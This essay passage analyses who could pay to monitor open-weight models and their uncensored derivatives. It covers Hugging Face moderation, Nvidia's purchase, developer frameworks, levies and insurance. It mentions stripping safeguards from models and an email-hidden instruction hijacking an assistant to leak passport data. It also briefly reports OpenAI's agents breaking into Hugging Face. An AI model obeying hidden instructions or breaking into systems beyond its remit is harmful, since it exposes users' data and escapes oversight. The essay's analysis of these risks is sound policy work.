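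These bans do not mention models with their safeguards removed. The closest clause, in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, restricts "content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code". Read literally, it could cover Nightjar, which will try to write attack code for anyone who asks, though not very well. It could also cover any good programming model that a user has prompted past its refusals, so Hugging Face is unlikely to read it so broadly.

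In practice, Hugging Face seems to tolerate such models. When a publisher called UnfilteredAI uploaded one, a Hugging Face staff member opened a discussion, *Add the "Not-For-All-Audiences" Tag*, to request that label. The page now warns of sensitive content. This fits the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, which favours weighing the tensions in each context over applying one rule to everything.

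A hub could reasonably tolerate uncensored models because security staff need models that will discuss attacks, and researchers remove safeguards to study how they fail. A ban would also be hard to define. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored language models in cybercrime, includes GPT-J and GPT-Neo among the earliest examples on Hugging Face. These general-purpose models date from a time when developers did not usually train models to refuse anything. A rule against models that fail to refuse would therefore cover many that nobody had tampered with.

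*Consiglieres in the Shadow* found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face. The number of new ones per month rose from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025. They averaged 15,461 downloads each, but the tenth most popular had about 2.6 million, so a typical one probably had far fewer than the average. Only 16.5% carried the "Not-For-All-Audiences" tag, which Hugging Face uses to tell visitors what to expect and which uploaders can add themselves. The figure shows how often visitors get a warning. It does not measure enforcement, although the paper reads it as evidence of weak moderation because it treats the tag as a sign that Hugging Face has found a breach of its policy.

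A later count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), used 55 search terms, including some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 prolific uploaders. This produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 then sorted them and classed 12,360 as connected with removing safeguards:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
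| Merged models | 547 |
| Malicious datasets | 178 |

Two-thirds of the total are compressed copies. If Hugging Face delisted Nightjar, it would also have to find the smaller versions other users made to run on ordinary laptops. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model, which gives people a reason to keep a copy available somewhere.

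The true number is probably higher. At 872 a month, Hugging Face would have gained another 10,000 uncensored models in the year after the first count ended, yet the second count is only slightly larger. The two projects must have defined or searched for the models differently. A search by keyword and known uploader would also miss Nightjar, which has an innocuous name and an unknown uploader. Still, outside researchers found more than 12,000 repositories. Hugging Face could run the same search on its own database daily, so most of these models are probably still there because it permits them.

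Both counts of uncensored models cover only Hugging Face, so they are weak evidence of how other hubs enforce their rules. Those rules depend on what each hub hosts and where it operates, so a model banned on one hub may be acceptable on another. Civitai specialises in image models, for which refusals matter less than who or what appears in the pictures. It allows a good deal of adult sexual material but bans models made to imitate real people. ModelScope belongs to Alibaba and has to follow Chinese law, which restricts political as well as sexual content.

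### What has made hubs change their rules

In April 2025, Civitai restricted several kinds of sexual content to satisfy payment firms. It still lost its card processor in May, and then banned models that imitate real people, partly so that other payment firms would work with it. Pressure from payment firms is quick and needs no new law. But it works best on sites that sell to individuals by card, and payment firms have shown much more concern about pornography than about models that write attack code.

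Hugging Face changed its terms because of Australian law. eSafety, the Australian regulator, had warned the company that Australians were downloading its models to make child sexual exploitation material, some of it depicting real children. In November 2025 eSafety announced that Hugging Face now required all account holders to take steps to minimise the risk of their uploads being used to make such material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns that an uploader has broken this rule, it must enforce the rule or risk penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The rule applies to uploaders everywhere, so a country of moderate size changed the terms worldwide. However, the clause requires only unspecified "appropriate steps", which an uploader could easily claim to have taken.

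Press exposure seems to have had less effect. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported on models for making fake pornography of teenage celebrities. Before publication, Transformer sent Hugging Face the address of every page it had reviewed, but when the article appeared, the company had not banned the prolific uploaders whose accounts the reporters had examined. Its head of communications, Brigitte Tousignant, said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it. She did not answer when Transformer asked whether the company was looking for such models itself.

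A hub that waits for reports can also miss copies of a model it has removed. eSafety raised this problem with GitHub, citing research that linked the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 to child abuse imagery. The regulator thought the original might be gone from GitHub, but that the same model, or one substantially the same, was still available there. To prevent this, a hub has to search for copies of whatever it removes, including altered ones.

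All these episodes centred on sexual images, although the Australian rules also cover terrorist material. None of the episodes required a hub to look for language models that help with fraud or hacking. If hubs tighten their rules mainly under outside pressure, their monitoring will probably be strongest on the harms they have been pressed about and weak elsewhere.

### Who would pay a hub to test behaviour

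A hub leads its market by having the most models and users. Hugging Face has 18 million users and is aiming for 100 million, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Anything that slows uploads works against that goal. Charging uploaders for a test would be worse, because many are hobbyists who could move to another site.

Business customers have more money, and their needs probably explain why Hugging Face checks files much more thoroughly than models' answers. A malicious file harms whoever downloads it, possibly a paying customer. Nightjar harms the recipients of its scam letters, who have no dealings with the hub.

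The security firms' business model has the same limits. Protect AI gathers data from its work on Hugging Face and sells companies a product, Guardian, that blocks threats automatically. A similar arrangement could pay for some behavioural tests. A company choosing an open model for its customer-service desk might well pay to learn whether instructions hidden in an email could hijack the model. But it would have no reason to pay for a test of Nightjar, which it doesn't intend to use.

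Legal risk could discourage testing. Under the Australian rules, Hugging Face has to act when it becomes aware that an uploader has broken its terms, and eSafety reminded GitHub of a similar duty to act on models it knows people have used to make abuse material. If a hub tests 10,000 models and 2,000 produce such material, it has 2,000 cases to deal with and a record of when it learned of each, both of which it would have avoided by not testing. Concern for reputation encourages hubs to test, but mainly after a scandal. A law requiring testing would remove the advantage of not knowing, though it would not by itself provide the money.

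A government or foundation could pay a hub to run the tests, and a contract might require it to publish the results. The hub's owner could also fund the tests, and Hugging Face's owner may soon be Nvidia.

### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

On September 3, 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion towards keeping employees. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported that, as of December 4, the companies still expected to complete the sale in the first half of 2027, but regulators had not yet cleared it. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, and the board reinstated him on November 23, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue,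 said the upheaval at Nvidia had not stopped the plan.

The US Justice Department has been asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition, and whether it would let Nvidia capture a fundamental distribution point for AI, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. Such inquiries are routine for large mergers and may come to nothing.

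Delangue had previously kept more distance from Nvidia. In *It's Official*, Lilly (2026) writes that Delangue turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and has called concentration of power the biggest risk in AI.

Huang has promised to keep the hub open. In Nvidia's announcement, he wrote that developers would remain free to choose their models, cloud services and chips, and that Hugging Face would keep supporting models "from every model builder". He also offered Nvidia's help with safety and model evaluation, but gave no budget or plan for either and did not mention moderation.

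The purchase could solve the funding problem. Nvidia makes the chips on which Hugging Face runs its paid hosting, so it could supply the computing for behavioural tests more cheaply than almost anyone else. Nvidia also has reason to avoid a scandal. *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026), an AI-generated summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing on secwatch.observer, reports that the company listed government restrictions on open-source models as a risk to the platform. Such restrictions would become more likely if a derivative model from Hugging Face helped cause a disaster.

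The same concern that gives Nvidia good reason to remove the worst models also gives it a reason to keep bad news private. Fortune (2026) explains that people who download open models usually run them on the company's chips, so a thriving supply of open models protects Nvidia's main business. Removing Nightjar would cost Nvidia almost nothing in chip sales. Publishing evidence that thousands of popular derivatives will help with fraud could cost it a great deal if companies then went back to closed models or legislators took notice.

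Nvidia also has more than 500 of its own models on Hugging Face. As the hub's owner, it would decide whether to label or delist competitors' models, and it might have to publish a poor result for one of its own. The Indian Express expects rival chip designers to be less willing to rely on the hub, and developers could become wary for similar reasons. If Hugging Face delisted a popular derivative of Qwen after a fair test, Alibaba, Qwen's developer, could plausibly complain that Nvidia was suppressing a competitor. Nvidia might prefer to leave the derivative up to avoid the argument.

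Alibaba has the same conflict of interest at ModelScope, since it runs the hub and also develops Qwen. If Nvidia completes its purchase, two of the main places to download open models will belong to companies that publish models there. Outside testers could act as a check on both companies, but they would need the hubs' records, and Huang's promises about openness do not commit Nvidia to sharing them.

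## The case for making releasing developers pay

Nobody could have made Nightjar if Heron's developer had kept the weights private. Yet when Nightjar helps a fraudster write to a bank's customers, the customers bear the whole cost. Economists call such a cost an externality, and the usual remedy is to charge whoever causes it, as governments do with factories that pollute rivers. If the developer had to pay for monitoring Heron after release, it would weigh that expense before publishing the weights, while it could still decide not to.

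The developer also knows Heron better than any outsider. It has the training data, the earlier versions it never published and the results of its own tests. Some monitoring tools work only if the developer builds them in before release. For instance, it could train Heron to give an odd answer to a secret question, which would help a watcher recognise the model under another name. Casper and colleagues caution that fine-tuning, merging, pruning or quantization can make current watermarks undetectable. Even so, a mark that survived in some derivatives would save the watcher work.

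The developer can also act on what a watcher finds. If people keep turning Heron into a fraud tool, the developer can train the next version differently. Many developers also run a hosted copy of their open model, and the abuse they see there gives them some idea of what people do with downloaded copies.

These reasons support having the developer pay and share what it knows more than having it do the monitoring, because it would be reporting on its own product. The developer could voluntarily commit to monitoring its models or funding others who do, or a law could impose a levy to pay for oversight.

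### What developers have promised

In November 2026 Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.2, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published guidance for developers of the most capable open models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green-zone model if the risk would stay acceptable even after hostile fine-tuning, and should then track the model's effects through whatever feedback it can get. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model and hold back a red-zone one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because the developer of an open model cannot add protections later.

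Tse and colleagues suggest three indirect ways to monitor models after release. Developers can study abuse of similar models that run on company servers, examine derivatives on public hubs, and share warnings with one another. The watcher did something close to the second with Heron's 141 derivatives. Tse and colleagues accept that developers would still not see most use of their models.

The framework does not specify who would pay or set a budget. Tse and colleagues expect hubs and the companies that deploy models to take over customer checks and the monitoring of use, and they leave open who is responsible when a stranger modifies a model to do harm. They also limit the guidance to models near the frontier, so it would not cover Heron, with its 8 billion parameters, or the small image generators behind much of the documented abuse.

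Z.ai had already tried a staged release. On August 14, 2026 it announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. During the delay, it gave selected security partners access and strengthened its controls. It then released the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's permanent requirement that organisations register before using their most capable hacking models.

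Two weeks gives defenders a head start and the developer a last chance to find a serious fault. But close observation ended on the day the public could start making derivatives.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. Meta applies the same standards to open and closed releases. Before publishing weights, it promises to train the model further on dangerous subjects to estimate how capable others could make it. It will also publish a report on each frontier model and update the report if, for example, the model plays a part in a major incident. For an open model, such an update depends on somebody telling Meta about the incident.

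Meta's framework lists "more advanced methods for performing post-deployment monitoring of models" as a subject for future research. Tse and colleagues cite it as evidence that developers acknowledge a gap in monitoring open-weight models. Meta's wording is milder, since the company refers to models in general and says only that it will keep working on better methods.

Thinking Machines Lab released the open-weight model Inkling in July 2026. About two weeks later it published *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, which proposes widening access to future models in steps. Defenders would try a model first, vetted users could then fine-tune it on the company's servers, and the public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. The company would move to the next step only if the evidence supported it, but it had not yet decided what evidence would be enough or what would make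 it stop. It promised to publish more detail.

Four outside organisations tested Inkling before its release. Its developer also fine-tuned versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, and found that they were no more dangerous than open models already available. This test is reasonable for one model, but each model in a long series could pass it while being slightly more dangerous than the one before, so Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend as well.

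Thinking Machines acknowledged that most of the defensive work happens outside its lab, and it now funds some of it. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service. The suggested topics include safeguards that resist tampering and estimates of the worst a model could do. None involves tracking derivatives after release, although the company welcomes other ideas. Credits would cover the computing for some tests of Nightjar, but they would not pay someone to search hubs for it or take a call from the police.

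### What developers reported in 2025

These promises go well beyond what most developers had reported a year earlier. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten popular model families and found reported tests of altered versions only for gpt-oss. Six of the ten mentioned keeping harmful material out of the training data, in anywhere from a sentence to a whole section. None reported a staged release or provenance methods, which identify a model and trace its descent. The documentation for one of the ten, Z.ai's GLM-4.5, mentioned none of the safeguards they counted. About a year later, Z.ai was staging the release of GLM-5.3.

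Casper and colleagues give three possible explanations for the gaps: developers don't use these techniques, they use them without saying so, or the techniques don't yet work well enough. Developers wouldn't be at fault for the third. The count also doesn't reflect quality, so a useless measure described at length would look better than a good one described in a sentence.

The count could also have missed some monitoring. If a company paid someone to follow its model's derivatives on Hugging Face, a technical report written for the launch would probably not mention it. The count left out separate filter models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and it predates Inkling, whose developer has since reported tests of altered versions. Still, if several of the ten were running serious monitoring programmes, it is a little surprising that none mentioned any way to recognise its own model.

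### How far a promise can be relied on

A company can rewrite its own promise, so a monitor whose budget depended on one could lose its funding in the next revision. Under Meta's first framework, from February 2025, the company would stop developing a model that reached "critical" risk and would not release one at "high" risk. The 2026 version allows development or release if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate or lower. The new rule may be more sensible, and Meta published a log of the changes.

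Competition adds to the problem, because a developer that pays for monitoring has an expense its rivals avoid. Casper and colleagues think companies currently have little incentive even to research strong safeguards for open models. They also point out that some major developers do not consistently promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their models in good faith. Such a promise would cost a developer almost nothing and would help anyone who monitors its models, whoever funds the work.

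Developers can also pool their money. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million from those four companies and several philanthropists. The fund gives grants to outside researchers. A shared fund makes researchers less dependent on any one company and can support work that no single company would pay for. But membership in the forum is voluntary, and developers outside it don't have to contribute. The fund's grants also suit research projects with an end date better than an inventory that somebody has to update every day for years.

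### How a levy works

To design a levy, a government has to decide whom to charge, what to base the charge on and who spends the money. The EU has made these decisions for large online platforms. Under Article 43 of the Digital Services Act, its law on online content, the European Commission charges platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It estimates what supervising them will cost in the coming year and divides the bill roughly in proportion to users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, which is its profit after all expenses and taxes. If C is the Commission's total cost, uᵢ a company's users and Pᵢ its profit, the charge is, in simplified form,

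feeᵢ = the smaller of C × uᵢ / Σu and 0.0005 × Pᵢ.

When a company's charge reaches its limit, the others make up the difference. The Commission spends the money on its own supervision, so the companies cannot choose their supervisor or cut its budget after a bad report. The Commission collects the charge every year, and the first round was meant to raise about €45 million, several times the AI Safety Fund's starting sum.

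Under this limit, a platform with a profit of €1 billion pays at most €500,000, and one that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta has complained that profitable companies therefore pay for the supervision of unprofitable ones. Many AI developers also make losses, so the same formula could exempt some whose models most need monitoring.

Meta and TikTok challenged their bills, and on September 10, 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set them. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in those decisions, and the court held that it should instead have used a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court left the charges in effect for up to 12 months so the Commission could correct the mistake.

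The fault was procedural, but it shows how much can depend on a method of counting. Researchers already count model downloads in different ways, and a developer with a large bill would argue for whichever method gave the lower figure. A levy on downloads would therefore need a counting method defined in the law itself or in properly made secondary rules.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect in January 2027. It sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to register large AI developers, and appears to let the office recover its costs from them. The law mainly covers developers' own safety plans and reports of serious incidents, so the charge would not pay for tracking derivatives unless the office's duties grew. It also applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

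Inkling falls well short of that amount of computing. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that the model has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion at a time, and that Thinking Machines trained it on 45 trillion tokens, the small units into which a developer divides its training data. A standard estimate of the number of operations is

operations ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters in use and D the number of tokens. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and adjusting the model afterwards takes about four more. For Inkling this gives 6 × (41 × 10⁹) × (45 × 10¹²), or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, roughly a ninth of New York's threshold. The estimate leaves out any later stages of training, though these would have to be enormous to close the gap.

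### One levy on three bases

Suppose a government wants to charge three developers. Heron's developer has $3 million in annual revenue, and people download Heron 30 million times a year. Training the model's 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. A larger company, with revenue of $200 million, publishes an open model called Osprey, which gets 5 million downloads a year and took as much computing to train as Inkling. The third developer sells only closed models, has revenue of $20 billion and used 10²⁶ operations to train its latest one. All the rates below are invented.

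| Base and rate | Heron's developer | Osprey's developer | Closed developer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, at 0.05% | $1,500 | $100,000 | $10 million | $10.1 million |
| Training compute, at $1 million per 10²⁵ operations | $72,000 | $1.1 million | $10 million | $11.2 million |
| Downloads, at 10 cents each | $3 million | $500,000 | $0 | $3.5 million |

If the government exempted the closed developer, the levy on revenue would raise only about $100,000 and the levy on computing about $1.2 million. Raising $10 million from the other two developers would require almost 5% of their revenue. The levy on downloads would still raise $3.5 million, but most of that would come from Heron's developer, whose bill would equal its entire revenue for the year.

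Each base also has practical problems. Downloads are the best measure of how far a model has spread, but automated software inflates them, and a rival could deliberately inflate them to raise a developer's bill. Computing is hard for an outsider to check. The developer also pays for it only once, while monitoring continues for years, so the government would have to repeat the charge or save part of it. Revenue is the easiest to verify because it appears in company accounts, but it is a poor measure of how widely a free model has spread.

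Revenue therefore seems the best base for the levy if it covers closed developers too. If it covers only open ones, computing is probably a better base, with an exemption for small companies. A government could also give a discount to developers that make monitoring easier by publishing worst-case tests or building in a reliable way to identify their models.

### Who would bear the charge

A developer may earn nothing from weights it gives away. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model to customers, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of the computing. Much of the benefit then goes to users, and little returns to the developer as income.

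Many developers publish free models to support something they sell. Thinking Machines sells a fine-tuning service, and Nvidia sells chips. A levy on a company's total revenue would reach this income, whereas a levy on revenue from the weights alone would raise almost nothing. For developers with no income at all, such as universities, the government could charge the companies that host open models for paying customers. These hosts may have thin margins, so their customers would probably bear most of the cost. This is fair enough, since the customers benefit from the free model too.

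Another difficulty is that many of the leading releasers are Chinese. The Manhattan Institute cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models received 41% of the site's downloads in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. It also reports 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese models would therefore create much of the monitoring work, and an American levy that their developers did not pay would put American developers at a disadvantage.

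The EU's charge on platforms applies to TikTok, which has a Chinese parent company, so a charge on developers could also apply to foreign companies. Whether a government could legally collect from a developer with no business in its territory is a separate question. Charging hosts would avoid part of this problem, because an American cloud company could pay for serving Qwen just as it would for serving Heron. Z.ai's staged release also suggests that some Chinese developers would accept voluntary commitments, though a two-week delay is a smaller commitment than funding years of monitoring.

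Small developers might respond to a levy by no longer releasing weights, and defenders would bear some of the loss. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the safeguards on leading closed models blocked the company's staff from using them to analyse the attack, according to the Manhattan Institute. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.ai, on their own servers. Z.ai receives no payment for such benefits, so a levy that charged open developers for the harm their models do, without crediting them for the benefits, would discourage too many releases.

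An exemption for small companies answers most of this objection. The watcher could still examine small models that do serious harm, because the rule on who pays need not limit what it tests. A levy on a few large companies could fund tests of Nightjar even if neither the stranger who made it nor Heron's developer contributed. This weakens the principle that whoever causes a risk should pay for it, but it would spare hobbyists paperwork that they could otherwise avoid by uploading under another name.

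A levy limited to open releases would benefit closed developers, who would pay nothing while their competitors' costs rose. Three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a warning about open models with advanced cyber skills. His concern may well be justified, but a government that charged only the competitors who release their models for free would appear to favor OpenAI.

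Including closed developers would solve this, and it would also raise most of the money in two of the three cases in the table. They would object that they already pay to monitor their own models and would now be subsidising their rivals. A government could deduct some of what they spend on their own monitoring, and could also offer them something in return. The Manhattan Institute proposes letting leading American developers cooperate on security without breaking competition law, provided that they regularly release capable open models that have passed independent tests. A government could add a monitoring fee to those conditions, which the proposal does not include. Developers would then have to pay the fee only if they wanted the legal protection.

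## The case for insurers

Unlike a developer paying a monitoring levy required by law, an insurer might pay for monitoring by choice, because it loses money when it misjudges a risk. Suppose a travel company runs its customer-service assistant on Heron and buys insurance against the assistant's mistakes. If an instruction hidden in an email makes the assistant leak customers' passport details, the insurer pays. Before setting a price, the insurer would therefore want to know how easily people can hijack Heron.

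In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist compare AI to fire in eighteenth-century Philadelphia, where insurance rewarded people who put up safer buildings. Dattani and Kvist founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance, and Trout now works there, so all three have a stake in the argument. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) says he finished the underlying research before joining and that AIUC did not pay for it.

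The fire example also shows why an insurer might pay for something its customers would not. A fireproof house protects the houses next to it, which matters little to its owner but matters to an insurer that covers the whole street. Similarly, a test of Heron might cost too much for one travel company but be cheap for an insurer with a thousand customers who use the model.

### From a claim to a monitoring programme

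After the leak, the travel company makes a claim. The insurer investigates and learns that the attack exploited a weakness in Heron. It doesn't know how many of its other customers run the same model, so it asks them when they renew their policies. It then charges more to those using Heron without extra protection, which gives them a reason to add it or switch models.

The insurer can also attach conditions to the policy, such as requiring customers to retest their assistant whenever they change the model and to act within a week on any serious warning about it. A customer who ignored the warning could lose its cover. The insurer might also share details of the claim with other insurers. One leak is weak evidence of a flaw in Heron, but 30 similar claims across the industry would justify paying somebody to examine its popular derivatives. By this stage the insurers need an up-to-date inventory,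 lineage tracing and regular retests, which make up most of a monitor's work.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes these tools as remedies for moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. It cites an American study of car insurance in which safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring for a possible discount, and then became 30% safer.

### When a subscription pays for itself

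Trout reports that technology companies typically pay between 0.3% and 3% of a policy's limit each year for errors and omissions insurance, which covers them when their product or service fails a client. Trout also reports that insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims.

Take a policy with a limit of $5 million and a premium of 1%, or $50,000. If the insurer pays out half of that, it expects $25,000 in claims per customer. Now suppose that a tenth of those claims come from faults in open models, and that a monitor's warnings would prevent a fifth of them. The warnings would save $500 per customer each year. If passing them on and checking that customers act costs $100 each, the insurer is $400 better off. The number of customers it needs to cover the subscription is

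customers = S / (P × l × a × r − c),

where S is the price of the subscription, P the premium, l the share of premiums paid out, a the share of claims due to open models, r the fraction of those that warnings prevent, and c the cost of acting on them. For a subscription of $300,000, the answer is 300,000 / 400, or 750 customers.

A large insurer could easily have that many. But the result depends heavily on r, which is the hardest number to estimate. If warnings prevented only a twentieth of the relevant claims, the saving would fall to $25 per customer after costs, and the insurer would need 12,000 customers.

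Competition weakens an insurer's incentive to pay for monitoring. The insurer keeps the saving only until the policy ends, when a rival can offer the now safer customer a lower price. If the monitor publishes its warnings, rivals that never subscribed will save money too. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) describes safety research as a public good that competing insurers have to coordinate to provide.

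### The car insurers' testing institute

American car insurers did coordinate. Together they fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit that crash-tests cars and publishes safety ratings. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, pools insurers' claims data and compares losses by make and model.

According to Trout, a few large insurers could agree to share the cost far more easily than hundreds of millions of drivers could. Insurers also profit from improvements that a carmaker might not, such as headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers, and buyers have more reason to trust them than a carmaker rating its own cars. Trout cites research by Matthew Brumbelow (2022), who found that the institute's headlight ratings were correlated with nighttime crash rates, so the ratings seem to measure something relevant to road safety. But Trout considers this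 kind of cooperation between insurers an exception.

Open models lack several of the conditions that helped the IIHS. Almost every American driver has to carry insurance, so claims provide a fairly full record of crashes, but many companies that use AI don't know whether their policies cover it. Investigators can usually examine a car after a crash and identify it by its number, but nothing in a scam letter shows that Nightjar wrote it. A crash rating also applies to every car of the same design, while each of Heron's derivatives might behave differently. Finally, a bad rating reduces a carmaker's sales, but it wouldn't put that pressure on the stranger who uploaded Nightjar, who sells nothing.

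Insurers could fix some of this for their business customers. They could require each company to record the digital fingerprint of the model it runs, which would work much like a car's identification number. A ratings institute for the open models that companies use looks feasible on those terms, but it would have little reason to look for Nightjar.

### Exclusions and specialist policies in 2025 and 2026

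Insurers have lately worked hard to avoid AI claims. Many American insurers take their policy wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, according to Verisk's description in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. All three depend on whether generative AI led to the harm, so a company gains nothing under them by choosing a well-tested model.

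According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, each asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet.

It is unclear how many customers have lost cover. In July, a lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were filing to use the ISO exclusions, but that their use might stay unknown until policies came up for renewal. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies did not mention AI. By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out that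 ordinary policies still cover many AI losses. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

Start-ups including AIUC, Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch have begun to offer dedicated AI cover or help insurers price it. AIUC combines a safety standard, independent audits and insurance, and its prices reflect how safe a system is, according to Fortune (2025). In February 2026 it announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and financial losses from false statements by the company's AI agents, and that traditional insurers back it.

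AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, comes close to requiring customers to disclose which model they run. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must check the suppliers of their underlying models, including how those suppliers handle data and security. A company that had downloaded an anonymous derivative would struggle to complete that check. A promotional profile in the newsletter Why You Should Join says that certificates last a year and that technical tests take place at least every quarter.

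Customers pay for these tests, but the tests cover a company's product. Heron would be tested only if a certified product ran on it, and then only with that company's filters and instructions in place.

### Whether cyber insurance improved security

Insurers have already had a chance to make software safer by selling cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to help the market grow. It hoped insurers would identify the best security measures and offer discounts for using them. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue from the market's history that insurers mostly did not do this.

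Cyber insurers sent customers long questionnaires about their security but found it hard to check the answers. A company can truthfully say it encrypts its data and still do it badly. Most insurers therefore set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so better security did not make insurance cheaper. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took them by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because AI systems are even harder to assess and the risks change quickly.

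Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they broadly agree on requiring certain measures, including multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity as well as a password. An article in Tech Policy Press also credits insurers' caution with helping to make that measure standard.

Cyber insurers also have a good financial record. Trout reports that American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premiums in 2017, even though two worldwide attacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya, cost insurers about $3 billion. Payouts rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which he attributes to the pandemic, and have since fallen back. These figures show that insurers charged enough overall to cover claims, but they are weak evidence that customers became harder to hack, because an insurer can profit from badly protected companies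 by charging them all more.

Research on insurers' behaviour is less encouraging. Trout cites an empirical study by Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham (2021), which found that new data and technology had changed how insurers advertised and priced policies but had a "minimal" and "largely symbolic" effect on what they did. He also cites work by Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods (2022) on how some of the lawyers whom insurers supply after an attack stop investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. An AI monitor that relied on insurers for incident data could run into the same problem.

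None of this evidence compares break-ins at insured companies with break-ins at similar uninsured ones, so it can't settle whether insurance improved security. Studies of pollution offer more direct evidence. In Trout's summary, insurance seems to reduce rare, severe accidents such as oil spills and leaks from waste storage tanks, but it has a weak effect on small, frequent pollution and sometimes makes it worse. Scam letters are a small, frequent harm, so this is a bad sign for using insurance against Nightjar.

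Measures that work against hackers may not work for AI. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. Kenneally's company sells evidence to insurers, so she would benefit if they needed something new.

### Harm that falls outside the policy

The stranger who made Nightjar will not buy insurance, and no insurer would cover deliberate fraud. Trout accepts this limit, writing that insurers "will never replace the police".

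The bank's customers, who lose money to the scam letters, have no contract with Nightjar's maker or Heron's developer, and few are likely to be insured. If the bank refunds them, its insurer may bear some of the loss. But that insurer would gain little from knowing that Nightjar wrote the letters, and would probably get more for its money by making the bank check unusual payments, which works whichever model was used.

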